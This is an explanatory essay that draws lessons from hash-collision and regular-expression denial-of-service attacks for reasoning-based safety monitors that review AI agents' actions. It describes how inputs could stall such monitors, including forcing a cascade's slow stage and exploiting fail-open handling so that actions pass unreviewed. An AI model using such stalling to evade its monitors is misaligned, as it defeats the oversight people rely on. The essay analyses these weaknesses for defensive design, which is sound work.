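# What worst-case input attacks on classic software imply for reasoning-based safety monitors

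## What are worst-case inputs and reasoning-based safety monitors?

A worst-case input makes a program do the most work it can do for any input of that size. Such inputs are often rare in ordinary use, so programmers long tolerated them. In the early 2000s, security researchers showed that an attacker can construct them deliberately and stall a server with very little traffic. A reasoning-based safety monitor, or reasoning monitor, is a language model that checks content or actions for safety and writes out reasoning before its verdict. How much it writes depends on what it reads, so its computing time also varies from one input to the next. A few unusual inputs could therefore consume a large share of the available computing time, a problem that builders of web servers and programming languages faced two decades ago.

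### Average-case and worst-case cost

Computer scientists measure a program's running time by how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the input. The average-case running time is the mean over all inputs of size n, weighted by how likely each one is, and the worst-case running time is the maximum over those inputs. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) illustrates the difference with a binary tree, which keeps items in order by placing each new one to the left or right of those already stored. Inserting n items normally takes about n log n steps. If the items arrive already sorted, each one goes on the same side as the last, so the tree becomes a single chain and the total rises to about n² steps.

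The table gives the number of steps for some common rates of growth.

| Growth | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (n) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| n log n (base 2) | 33 | 664 | 9,966 |
| Quadratic (n²) | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Exponential (2ⁿ) | 1,024 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

At a billion steps per second, a quadratic-time program processes 1,000 items in a millisecond, so nobody notices a problem. With a million items, it takes about 17 minutes, while a linear-time program takes only a millisecond. An exponential-time program would take about 40 trillion years to process 100 items.

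An average-case figure holds only while inputs come from the source the analyst assumed, and an attacker is a different source. A worst-case bound is a limit on the work a program does that holds for every input of a given size, whoever chose it. Establishing one takes a proof or an exhaustive check. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of inputs that slow AI systems down, reserves "worst case" for maxima established in one of these ways, because most of the studies it covers only search for inputs that require a lot of work and report what they find. If a search finds an input that requires 30 times the normal amount of work, the true maximum is at least that high and may be much higher.

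### Attacks that exploit the work per request

In an algorithmic complexity attack, the attacker sends a small input chosen to trigger a program's slowest behaviour. This is a form of denial of service, an attack that makes a service unavailable. The more familiar form is a flood, in which the attacker sends so many requests, or such large ones, that the network or server runs out of capacity. Operators counter floods by limiting request rates, filtering out malformed traffic and buying spare capacity.

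Those defences do little against a complexity attack, which overloads a system by making each request take a lot of work to process. Every request can be well formed and of ordinary size, so rate limits and size filters let the attack through. Crosby and Wallach overwhelmed a dedicated server using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem provides. They attacked its hash tables, which are structures that normally find a stored item in roughly one step.

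The usual measure of this leverage is the amplification factor, the work needed to process an input divided by the work needed for a normal input of the same kind. If a typical check takes 200 units of work and another input takes 4,000, the factor is 20. The result depends heavily on what counts as normal. Gu and colleagues recommend comparing an attack input with the median of a set of harmless inputs, fixed in advance and matched for task, length and hardware. They also warn that a very small denominator can produce a large factor with little practical effect, and that a twentyfold rise in work need not mean a twentyfold rise in waiting time.

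### Tokens and reasoning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word or part of a longer one. It handles a request in two phases with quite different computing demands. In the reading phase, the hardware can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel in one forward pass (a single run through all the model's layers). The computation this takes depends mainly on the prompt's length, which an operator can measure and limit before the model starts.

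In the generation phase, the model produces one token at a time, and each token requires another pass that can't begin until the previous token is finished. Generation continues until the model emits a special end signal or the software running it imposes a stop. The number of steps therefore depends on the model's own output, so anyone who influences that output also influences how much computation generation takes.

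Reasoning models generate what are called reasoning tokens before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, they may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem, and OpenAI bills them as output. In one example from the guide, the prompt is 75 tokens and the output is 1,186, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens. The user sees at most the remaining 162.

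This growth looks mild compared with the entries in the table above. The compute needed for generation is roughly linear in the number of tokens generated, with each token requiring somewhat more as the text before it lengthens. But the relevant n is the length of the output, and the operator can inspect only the input that the attacker submits. An operator who knows that a sorting program's input has 1,000 items can state the worst case, but one who knows that a prompt has 75 tokens can infer little about how long a model will reason over it.

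Operators can set a token cap, a limit on how many tokens a model may generate, which is enforced by the software running the model. OpenAI offers this setting and warns that a model may reach the cap before it produces any visible answer. The customer is then charged for the input and reasoning tokens but gets no answer. A safety monitor could likewise use up its token budget before it reaches a verdict.

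### Three kinds of monitor

Safety monitors (many papers call them guardrails) differ in how they arrive at a verdict, and their costs differ accordingly.

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules, such as a list of commands that a program may always run. Checking these rules takes almost no computation, and the amount is easy to bound, unless the rules use the kind of text-pattern matching that regular-expression attacks exploit.

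A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into safe and unsafe. It outputs a score or a single token, usually after one forward pass, so the compute it uses depends on the length of the input and hardly at all on the content. Its weakness is that it has to be retrained whenever the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy directly, but is trained on thousands of examples from which the policy must be inferred.

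Reasoning-based monitors take the policy itself as input. OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies to the content, and return a conclusion. A developer can rewrite the policy and use the new version the same day. The reasoning adds computing time, and in some of OpenAI's launches safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute.

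Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, found the same ordering when they attached six monitors to simulated household robots. Purely rule-based monitors added almost no overhead, and trained classifiers added a modest amount. Monitors that passed their checks to a large language model added the most, even when the model's job was to apply a set of rules. A monitor's overhead therefore depends more on whether a model has to generate text to apply its criteria than on whether those criteria are written as rules.

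*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) gives a rough formula for the difference in compute. If a reasoning monitor writes T tokens before its verdict, the ratio of its compute to a classifier's is at least about (T + 1) times the ratio of their model sizes. For T around 100 and a reasoning model three times as large, Na puts the gap at two orders of magnitude. The formula assumes each generated token requires a fresh pass over the whole input, but serving software commonly stores its intermediate results for the prompt and reuses them. The gap in compute can therefore be much smaller than the formula suggests when inputs are long. The gap in waiting time is harder to close because the monitor still has to generate its tokens one after another.

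Researchers disagree about how much reasoning improves a monitor. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, state that reasoning monitors significantly outperform monitors that only classify. Na objects that such comparisons usually involve different models with different training data, and so trained one small model twice on the same examples, with and without the reasoning. The two versions scored 81.35 and 81.42 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed harms and false alarms. Na allows that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. The test better isolates the effect of reasoning, but it covers only the labelling of prompts and responses, so it doesn't settle whether reasoning helps monitors that judge what an AI agent is about to do.

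Many deployed systems combine all three kinds. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program in which an AI model edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the agent's actions are checked in that mode. A fixed list first lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches. Edits inside the project folder also pass without a model's review. Most other actions go to a language model that is instructed to lean towards blocking and answers with a single token, yes to block or no to allow. The model examines the action again, this time with written reasoning, only if the first answer is yes. This arrangement is a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute sends only uncertain cases to one that uses more.

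On 10,000 real tool calls, the single-token filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the reasoning stage reduced that to 0.4%. Ordinary users therefore rarely trigger the reasoning stage. But the average running time of a cascade, like that of a hash table, describes ordinary traffic, and an attacker can force the slow check just by tripping the filter.

### Monitors that hold up the action

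A monitor can run alongside the system it watches, or it can hold each action until it has approved it. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal reasoning monitor alongside, so that the user sees a response without delay and the company can still intervene if the monitor finds something unsafe. This works for text, but much less well for an agent about to delete a database, because a verdict that arrives afterwards cannot undo the deletion. Monitors for agents therefore tend to hold each action for approval, which leaves the agent idle while the monitor reasons.

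*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of a separate reasoning model to review actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox (a restricted environment) and asks permission to step outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and denied 7, so nearly all the waiting was for actions that turned out to be acceptable. If each review takes five seconds, the 720 reviews add an hour in total, and a single input that stretches one review to five minutes takes as long as 60 normal reviews. Trębacz and colleagues accept that the design "sacrifices speed for security" compared with letting the agent run unchecked, and they track the added delay in production.

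Some checks will end without a usable verdict because the monitor hits a token cap or a timeout (a limit on elapsed time), or returns something that the software cannot interpret. The system around the monitor needs a rule for such cases. It fails open if it allows the action and fails closed if it blocks the action.

According to *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code, an action does not run if the monitor produces no verdict on it. But when the agent has delegated part of a task to a helper agent and the final review of the helper's work cannot go ahead, Claude Code passes the results on with a warning that they are unreviewed. This softer rule is defensible because each of the helper's actions was already subject to the ordinary checks. Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that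 a timeout does not prove an action unsafe.

If a system fails open, an attacker who stalls the monitor can get an action through unexamined. If it fails closed, the same attack stops legitimate work. Stalled cases could instead go to a person, but people are not reliable at this task. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled study, commissioned by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands slipped into their sessions, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It also announced that new sessions on the main individual and team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, 2026, making automated checks that hold up an agent's actions part of everyday software.

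### The comparison with classic software

Gu and colleagues call hash-collision and regular-expression attacks "the closest classical analogue" to attacks that inflate the work of an AI model. In both cases, an input of ordinary size triggers a disproportionate amount of computation, and the result may still be correct. A monitor can therefore return the right verdict on such an input, but late, and an operator who tracks only accuracy may not notice the problem.

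It is less clear whether the old repairs carry over. That depends largely on a distinction Crosby and Wallach drew in 2003 between operations that inherently take a lot of computation and those that do so only because the programmer chose a poor algorithm. The decryption a secure web server performs for each new visitor is of the first kind. Their example of the second is a web browser that slowed down badly when laying out nested tables. An engineer can fix the second kind by substituting a better algorithm that gets the same answer with less work. No such substitute exists for decryption, so the remaining options are to ration it or to make the client do work in exchange.

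A monitor's long reasoning may be necessary or avoidable. Na found that regenerating the reasoning changed a monitor's majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that much of the text was dispensable, at least for simple moderation. If that holds more widely, engineers can cut reasoning short without losing much accuracy. But if hard cases do need long reasoning, limiting it also limits how well the monitor can judge them.

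The candidate repairs are worst-case bounds, canonical forms (one standard representation for all inputs that count as equivalent), timeouts, and resource ceilings (a proven maximum on the total resources one safety check can use, whatever the input). Engineers could judge repairs to hash tables and regular expressions largely by whether they limited the work, because the correct output was clearly defined. A reasoning monitor has no such fixed reference, so a repair must also be judged by how often it changes the verdict, and in which direction.

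## What did hash-collision attacks show about average-case speed?

Hash tables are fast because their items usually spread out evenly. An attacker who can predict where items will land can send many that land in the same place, which slows the table to its worst case. Crosby and Wallach published this attack in 2003, and eight years later it still worked on most major platforms for building websites. Programmers have since repaired hash tables by limiting the number of items, changing the data structure and adding a secret key to the hash function. These repairs offer different guarantees, and people were still finding mistakes in the secret-key repair in 2026.

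### How collisions slow a hash table

A hash table stores each item under a key, such as the name of a field in a web form. The table is a row of numbered slots called buckets. To store an item, the program runs its key through a hash function, a short calculation that turns text of any length into a number. It then divides that number by the number of buckets and uses the remainder to pick the bucket. To find the item later, it repeats the calculation and goes straight to the same bucket.

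Two keys collide when they land in the same bucket. In the most common design, each bucket holds a list, and the program compares a new key with every key on that list to check for duplicates. The program adds buckets as the table fills, so the lists normally stay very short and an insertion takes roughly one step. If n keys land at random in b buckets, the chance that they all share one is (1/b)ⁿ⁻¹, which is negligible for any realistic table.

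An attacker can choose keys that do all share one. The first key then needs no comparisons, the second needs one, the third needs two, and the last needs n − 1. The total is

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2,

or about n²/2 when n is large.

Klink and Wälde (2011), in *Efficient Denial of Service Attacks on Web Application Platforms*, gave an example with 200,000 colliding ten-byte strings, about 2 MB in all. By the formula above, inserting them takes about 20 billion comparisons, or 20 seconds at a billion comparisons per second. Klink and Wälde's slides and the later slides of Aumasson, Bernstein and Boßlet, *Hash-flooding DoS reloaded*, both give 40 billion because they use n² without dividing by two. Ordinary keys of the same number and length would need roughly 200,000 steps, so the amplification factor is around 100,000. The factor grows with the size of the input, since doubling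 the number of colliding keys quadruples the work.

### The 2003 attacks and the Bro monitor

Crosby and Wallach identified three conditions for the attack. The attacker must know the hash function, be able to supply or predict the keys, and get enough of them into the table for the quadratic growth to matter.

A worst-case input can be specific to one hash function, as a test of the programming language Perl showed. The test used two files of about 90,000 colliding strings each, one for each of two Perl versions with different hash functions. Each version took almost two hours to load the file aimed at it and under two seconds to load the other.

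How much collisions slow a whole program also depends on how much other work it does. Squid, which stores copies of web pages to save bandwidth, took 14.6 minutes to load about 143,000 colliding addresses and 10.6 minutes to load random ones. Crosby and Wallach did not consider this a serious attack.

The result was much worse for Bro (since renamed Zeek), an intrusion detection system that watches network traffic for signs of an attack. Bro was itself a security monitor, and it had to process whatever strangers sent. Crosby and Wallach attacked the hash table that Bro used to detect port scans, in which an intruder tries many entry points on a network. Bro's processing rate fell from about 1,200 packets per second to 24. After six minutes of traffic at 16 kilobits per second, it was dropping as much as 71% of the packets it was meant to inspect.

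Bro needed 0.86 minutes of processor time to handle about 64,000 random packets, and only 0.02 of those minutes were in the hash table code. The same number of attack packets took 44.5 minutes, including 43.78 in the hash table code. An engineer looking for slow code under normal traffic would have had no reason to examine the hash table, because it used only about 2% of the processor time.

The test had some artificial features. Bro ran on a 450 MHz processor with only port-scan detection on, and Crosby and Wallach shortened one of its timeouts from five minutes to 30 seconds to speed up the experiment. Ordinary packets could overload this machine at about 400 kilobits per second, so the attack reduced the bandwidth an attacker needed by a factor of about 25. The shorter timeout probably made the attack look less severe, since Crosby and Wallach expected longer and larger backlogs with the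 normal setting.

Bro inspected copies of packets while the originals continued to their destinations. When it fell behind, traffic got through uninspected, so in effect Bro failed open. Crosby and Wallach pointed out that an intruder could overload Bro first and then carry out a second attack unobserved.

### The attack returns in 2011

Perl's developers added a random element to their hash function in 2003, and the main version of Ruby followed in 2008. Most other languages did not make this change. On December 28, 2011, at the Chaos Communication Congress in Berlin, Klink and Wälde showed that PHP, ASP.NET, Java, Python, older versions of Ruby and Google's V8 JavaScript engine were vulnerable. Klink and Wälde had found the idea in Perl's documentation. oCERT (2011), a security response team for open-source software, described the flaw as "practically identical" to the one reported in 2003.

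The attack worked against so many websites because web frameworks commonly put the fields of a submitted form into a hash table automatically. A site could be vulnerable even if its developers had never written code that used a hash table. The table gives Klink and Wälde's figures for a single request and for the traffic needed to keep one processor core constantly busy.

| Platform | Size of request | Processor time | Traffic to occupy one core |
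|---|---|---|---|
| PHP 5 | 8 MB | 288 minutes | 70–100 kbit/s |
| ASP.NET | 4 MB | 650 minutes | 30 kbit/s |
| Java (Tomcat server) | 2 MB | 44 minutes | 6 kbit/s |
| Python (Plone) | 1 MB | 7 minutes | 20 kbit/s |
| Ruby 1.8 | 2 MB | 6 hours | 0.72 kbit/s |

Some of the processor times are theoretical, because many servers abandon a request long before it would finish. PHP installations typically stopped after 60 seconds and ASP.NET after 90. These timeouts did not prevent the attack, because an attacker could use up PHP's full minute with about 500 KB of data and then send another request. That works out at roughly 67 kilobits per second to keep one core busy, close to the measured figure in the table.

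Microsoft released an emergency patch the next day. It had also published rules for detecting the attack with Snort, a program that scans network traffic. One of these rules introduced a slow check of its own. It ran on every packet, and its pattern matching could use a lot of processor time on a form with more than 20 fields. Microsoft's *ASP.NET security update is live* (2011) replaced it with a more efficient rule from the security company Sourcefire.

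### Limiting the number of keys

The quickest repair was to cap how many keys one request could contain. PHP's developers added a default limit of 1,000 form variables, and Microsoft chose the same number. Qualys' *Microsoft Releases MS11-100 for ASP.NET DoS Attack* (2011) reported that Microsoft left changing the hash function for a later update. With at most 1,000 keys, even if every key collides, the server makes only 499,500 comparisons, which take about half a millisecond at a billion per second. Tomcat's developers set the limit at 10,000 keys, which allows about 50 million comparisons.

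The limit bounds the worst-case number of comparisons needed to insert one request's keys. This bound requires no secret and no assumption about where the keys come from, and anyone can check it with simple arithmetic. But the limit also rejects legitimate requests that exceed it, and an attacker can still send many requests that stay below it.

A cap also protects only the places where programmers remember to apply it. Aumasson and colleagues found that Ruby on Rails, a popular web framework, blocked their colliding keys when sent as form fields, because its form-reading code limited the total size of the keys. They then turned to JSON, another common data format, which took a different route into the program. They concluded that fixing entry points one at a time was "not helping".

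A program can instead limit the work done inside the table. Daniel Bernstein's 1999 program dnscache, which stores recent answers to internet address queries, stopped searching a list after 100 entries and treated the item as missing. This was safe because dnscache could still get the right answer with a fresh query, so at worst it made an unnecessary one. Aumasson and Bernstein (2012) note in *SipHash* that this suits a cache but not most applications, which have to keep all the data they receive.

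### Changing the data structure

A balanced tree is a binary tree that rearranges itself so that no branch grows much longer than the others. Finding or inserting an item among n others takes about log n steps, whatever the items are. Inserting all 200,000 colliding strings therefore takes a few million comparisons instead of 20 billion.

Programmers could have used such trees from the start, but they generally preferred hash tables as simpler and faster. Duigou (2013), in *JEP 180*, proposed replacing the linked lists in Java's standard hash table with balanced trees in buckets where many keys collide. Ordinary tables keep their usual speed, and a bucket that an attacker fills becomes a tree, which has a better worst case. With this protection in Java 8, Java's developers removed an alternative string hash they had added to Java 7, according to *Collections Framework Enhancements in Java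 SE 8*.

The guarantee holds only if the program can put the keys in order, because a tree can't speed up a search without an ordering. Java defines an order for text strings, but not for every type of key a programmer may create. Developers at the software company Disy found that one of their applications was still vulnerable because it wrapped each string in a small custom class. Colliding strings made the program practically unusable when wrapped this way, though they did no harm when used directly as keys.

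### Keying the hash function

The third repair makes collisions unpredictable. When the program starts, it picks a random secret key and uses it in every hash calculation, so inputs that collide on one server will probably not collide on another. The attacker no longer knows the hash function, which removes the first condition for the attack.

Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, a method dating from 1979. The program picks a hash function at random from a family in which any two different inputs collide with at most a small probability ε. Since n inputs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of colliding pairs is at most about εn²/2. If the table has as many buckets as inputs, and ε is about 1/n, this comes to n/2, or about 100,000 expected comparisons between colliding keys for 200,000 strings. In preliminary tests, universal hashing made two Perl programs at most 10% faster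 or slower.

This guarantee averages over the program's random choice of hash function rather than over the inputs, so it covers inputs that an attacker selects, provided the attacker knows nothing about the secret key. Bad inputs still exist for every key. The approach also depends on hash tables returning the same items whichever hash function they use, so the randomness affects only speed. With a language model, randomness can also change the verdict.

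### Why weak keyed hashes failed in 2012

After the 2011 disclosures, several platforms adopted hash functions with a random starting value, or seed. By the end of 2012, Aumasson and colleagues had broken a number of these functions. Some platforms, including Ruby, used MurmurHash, which was designed to spread ordinary data evenly, not to resist an attacker. Much of its processing of the input did not involve the seed, so the researchers could produce sets of strings that collided under every seed, even if the seed was kept secret. oCERT (2012) listed three versions of Ruby and two of Java as affected.

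In April 2012, Python's developers put out two releases with optional hash randomisation, switched off by default. Aumasson and Bernstein showed that an attacker who saw just two outputs of the randomised hash function could work out the whole 128-bit secret, and they confirmed this on both releases.

They also questioned the universal hash function that Crosby and Wallach had recommended. A lookup takes slightly longer when the requested key collides with one already in the table, so an attacker can detect individual collisions by timing many requests. Because the function is linear, each collision reveals information about the secret, and after a moderate number the attacker can predict new ones. Many of the defences proposed since December 2011 had the same flaw. The calculation behind universal hashing was correct, but it applied only to an attacker who learns nothing about the hash outputs,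 and real hash tables leak some information about them.

Aumasson and Bernstein designed SipHash to meet the stricter goal of being a pseudorandom function. Someone without the key should be unable to distinguish its outputs from random numbers, even after seeing the outputs for many inputs of their own choosing. Learning where thousands of strings landed should not help an attacker predict where the next one will go. Application programmers then don't have to work out how much their software reveals through timing or the order of its output.

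SipHash has no proof that it meets this goal. Aumasson and Bernstein tested it against known methods of attack and invited other cryptographers to break weakened versions. Even if it is perfect, an attacker who can detect collisions can still find some by trial and error and resend them. But collecting n colliding strings this way takes about n² attempts, so the amplification factor grows only with the square root of the traffic. An attacker who sends 200,000 strings could collect about 450 that collide, whereas all 200,000 could collide under a weak function.

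The stronger goal required little extra computation. On one test machine, SipHash took 141 processor cycles to hash 16 bytes. Two fast functions that lacked its security took 82 and 126 cycles, and the older cryptographic function MD5 took 600. Ruby's developers used SipHash for their 2012 patch, and *PEP 456* (Heimes, 2013) proposed it as the default for text in Python 3.4.

### Recent regressions

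Keyed hashing protects a program only while the key is random, secret and properly used, and developers have repeatedly broken one of these conditions by accident. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, relies on V8, the engine Google built for Chrome. V8's developers added a random seed soon after the 2011 disclosures. According to V8's *About that hash flooding vulnerability in Node.js…*, releases from 2015 onwards again included a startup snapshot, a saved copy of the engine's initial memory that cuts its startup time from over 200 milliseconds to under 3. The snapshot contained hash tables already built with a seed, so every copy of a release used the same one. The original fix had carried a warning about this, but the engineers did not notice the problem until May 2017.

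The problem returned in Node.js 24, when V8 switched to a faster hash function, rapidhash. Node.js' *Tuesday, July 15, 2025 Security Releases* (2025) rated the flaw, CVE-2025-27209, as high severity and warned that an attacker could generate collisions without knowing the seed. Cheung (2026), in *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8*, traced it to a configuration gap that left some of the function's constants hardcoded. The V8 team did not class it as a vulnerability. In a browser, a malicious page usually freezes only its own tab, which the user can close, but on a server, one malicious request can delay everyone else's.

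Expat, a widely used XML parser, had two similar faults in 2026. Hartwork's *Expat 2.8.0 released* announced a fix for a secret value that contained too little randomness. Four months later, a notice on Openwall (2026) reported that Expat's code had misread the result of a request for random data, which made the attack possible again in some configurations. Routine tests are unlikely to reveal faults like these because a hash table with a predictable key still gives correct answers at normal speed on ordinary data.

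In March 2026, Node.js fixed another gap: V8 had been applying its seed to most strings but not to those that look like whole numbers. Cheung reports that about 2 MB of such strings could keep a powerful laptop busy for roughly half a minute. The developers could not switch to SipHash because V8 saves time by recovering the original number from its hash, which SipHash does not allow. They instead wrote a reversible keyed function, whose effect on four sets of speed tests was too small to distinguish from noise.

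The new function is deliberately designed for a weaker goal, which Cheung calls minimal HashDoS resistance. It assumes that the attacker cannot see hash values and that network delays make precise timing impractical. Aumasson and Bernstein had argued for the opposite assumption, since an attacker who can repeat a query often enough can average out the noise. Cheung's argument relies partly on limits outside the hash table. Express, a common framework for Node.js, accepts only 100 KB of data per request by default, far less than the 2 MB used in the demonstration. Such size limits were among the reasons the attack was judged difficult to carry out reliably, and they work even if someone discovers the secret.

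## What did regular-expression attacks show about guaranteed bounds?

Regular expressions are patterns that programs use to search and check text. With the usual matching method, an attacker can write a short text that takes years to check against some patterns. In 1968, the programmer Ken Thompson published a method whose running time has a proven limit for every text, and that limit doesn't depend on keeping anything secret. But Thompson's method cannot handle some features that programmers later relied on, so most languages adopted a method with no such limit. In 2019, one slow pattern in a firewall stopped most of the traffic through Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for many websites.

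### How a backtracking matcher gets stuck

A regular expression is a text pattern in which letters stand for themselves and a dot stands for any character. `a+` means one or more a's, `a*` means zero or more, and a vertical bar separates alternatives, so `cat|dog` matches either word. Websites use these patterns to check form fields, and firewalls use them to recognise malicious requests. In a regular-expression denial-of-service attack, or ReDoS, the attacker usually controls only the text being checked, while the pattern is part of the victim's software.

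A matcher often has more than one way to proceed. *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast* (Cox, 2007) gives the example of matching `abab|abbb` against the text `abbb`. A backtracking matcher tries the first alternative, fails partway through, returns to the start and tries the second, which succeeds. Two attempts take almost no time, but the number of attempts can multiply when the choice is inside a repetition.

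The textbook case is the pattern `(a+)+`, which matches one or more groups, each made of one or more a's. Suppose the pattern has to match the whole text, and the text is 30 a's followed by a b. The b rules out a match, but a simple backtracking matcher reports failure only after trying every way of dividing the a's into groups. A run of n a's has n − 1 gaps, and each gap either separates two groups or does not, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible divisions, or 536,870,912 for n = 30. At a billion divisions per second, 30 a's take about half a second, 40 take about nine minutes and 50 take about six and a half days.

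Cox measured this kind of growth with a related pattern. Perl took over 60 seconds to match a text of 29 characters, while Cox's implementation of Thompson's method, in under 400 lines of code, took 20 microseconds. For 100 characters, Cox estimated that Perl would take more than 10¹⁵ years, compared with less than 200 microseconds for the Thompson implementation.

Much slower growth can still bring down a website. Davis, Servant and Lee, in *Using Selective Memoization to Defeat Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)*, describe a 34-minute outage in July 2016 at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The site used a pattern to trim spaces and tabs from the ends of posts, and a post containing 20,507 tabs reached the front page. The matcher ran from the first tab to the end of the tabs, found other text there, then started again from the second tab, and so on. This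 took 20,507 + 20,506 + … + 1, or about 210 million, checks, the same kind of sum that colliding keys produce in a hash table. The system that distributed visitors among the servers treated the slow pages as a fault and took the servers offline.

### Tracking every possible state at once

Thompson's method first turns the pattern into a machine made of states joined by arrows. Each state represents a point that a match can reach in the pattern. The method builds the machine piece by piece, adding at most one state for each character or operator and at most two arrows out of each state.

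The matcher then reads the text once, keeping a list of all the states the machine could be in. For each character, it follows the matching arrows from every state on the list to build the next list. If two routes lead to the same state, the matcher lists that state only once.

Merging the routes is safe because whether the rest of the text can match depends only on the current state and the position in the text. A machine with m states may have 2ᵐ routes through it, but the list cannot hold more than m states, so the total work for a text of n characters is at most proportional to m × n. In the textbook case, roughly 100 state updates replace more than 536 million attempts.

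Unlike keyed hashing, this worst-case bound holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the pattern and the matcher's code.

Most programming languages nevertheless adopted backtracking. Thompson himself used it in early Unix tools, where the patterns were too simple to cause much trouble. Henry Spencer later wrote a free backtracking library that became the basis for the matchers in Perl, Python and other languages. Cox writes that Spencer did not know of a more efficient algorithm, but Davis and colleagues write that he knew of Thompson's method and chose backtracking because it was simpler and could support more features.

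Google began using its own state-tracking matcher, RE2, in 2006. Google's *RE2* (2010), which announced the code's public release, says Google built it because exponential running times would have been a serious problem in systems that process large amounts of data, and because backtracking could exhaust a program's stack memory and crash the server. According to Google's *RE2, a regular expression library*, RE2 works within a configurable memory budget and is meant to be safe even when untrusted users write the patterns.

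A guaranteed bound on matching time can make ordinary matches slower. If the first alternative is usually the right one, a backtracking matcher finds it immediately, while RE2 spends time evaluating all the alternatives in parallel. Some maintainers of backtracking matchers told Davis and colleagues that their matchers were faster on common queries.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A back-reference requires part of the text to repeat something matched earlier. The pattern `(cat|dog)\1` matches catcat and dogdog but not catdog. The matcher has to store the text that the brackets captured as well as the current state. A text of n characters contains about n²/2 possible pieces, so the list of states to track grows with the text, and the pattern alone no longer sets its maximum length.

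Matching with back-references is NP-complete when the pattern is part of the input, so an efficient general method would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe are hard. In practice, the pattern is usually fixed and only the text varies. Kumabe and Uezato (2026) studied this case in *On the Complexity of the Matching Problem of Regular Expressions with Backreferences*. Assuming a standard conjecture, they proved that some patterns with k captured pieces, reused without limit, need roughly n²ᵏ steps on a text of n characters. With two captured pieces and a text of 1,000 characters, that is about 10¹² steps, or 17 minutes at a billion steps per second.

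They also found a method that takes about n log² n steps for patterns that have at most one back-reference and use it only once. The method is complicated, and its running time grows exponentially with the pattern's length, so it is not yet ready for practical use.

RE2 also omits look-around, which checks a condition on nearby text without consuming it, such as a requirement that a password contain a digit. Look-around is easier to support than back-references. Davis and colleagues showed that a matcher that stores intermediate results can handle common forms of look-around in time proportional to the length of the text. For back-references, they could only reduce the matching time.

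Engineers therefore got the bound by giving up expressive power that most patterns don't use. Davis and colleagues report that at most 5% of general-purpose patterns use these extended features. In their collection of 537,806 patterns, only about 3,500 contained back-references, most commonly to find the quotation mark that closes a quoted string. A reasoning monitor could lose much more capability under a similar restriction, because each token it generates can depend on everything it has read and written so far, and nobody has a short list of states that could replace that history.

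Even without back-references, a short pattern can make the m × n bound large. A pattern can specify a number of repetitions, which a state-tracking matcher has to write out in full, so a few characters can produce thousands of states. The bound also covers only a single match. A program that searches for every match in a text may start a new search after each one, so its total running time can exceed m × n even if each search stays within it. *the quadratic problem nobody fixed*, a blog post on this gap, quotes the documentation of Rust's matcher, which gives a worst case proportional to m × n² for finding all matches.

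### How common slow patterns are

Of the 537,806 patterns from 193,524 software projects, 51,224 (9.5%) could take more than linear time in a typical backtracking matcher. *On the Impact and Defeat of Regular Expression Denial of Service* (2020), Davis's doctoral dissertation, likewise reports that the share is up to 10% of patterns used in practice and that this result held across eight popular languages.

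A slow pattern is dangerous only if an attacker can get a suitable text to it. Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 35 studies of ReDoS and found that most of them tested patterns in isolation or inside a software library. One study that examined live websites found 339 of 2,846 (about 12%) vulnerable. In another, a ten-second delay required texts of 100,000 to a million characters, but two common web servers accept only about 8,000 characters in a request's header. The reviewers knew of no publicly described attack that used ReDoS to take down a real service.

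Some developers therefore dismiss reports of slow patterns as noise. The Stack Overflow and Cloudflare outages are evidence against ignoring these reports, but neither involved an attacker. Ordinary use eventually produced a text that the pattern took too long to process. The 10% figure is best read as a measure of how often programmers write slow patterns without noticing, and it is weak evidence of how many services an attacker could stop.

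### Changing the engine, memoising or rewriting

Replacing a backtracking matcher with a state-tracking one removes the cause of the problem, but patterns that use back-references or look-around will no longer run. Others may run but give different results, because each programming language has its own dialect of regular expressions. In one study that Bhuiyan and colleagues cite, about a quarter of patterns differed in meaning or performance between languages. A firewall rule that matches slightly different text after the change may block legitimate visitors or let attacks through, and developers rarely test their patterns well enough to notice.

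Memoisation keeps the backtracking matcher but records each combination of state and text position from which it fails. If the matcher reaches the same combination by another route, it abandons that route immediately. It explores each of the m × n combinations at most once, so for any fixed pattern the time is again proportional to the length of the text. The matcher otherwise tries routes in the same order as before, so its results do not change.

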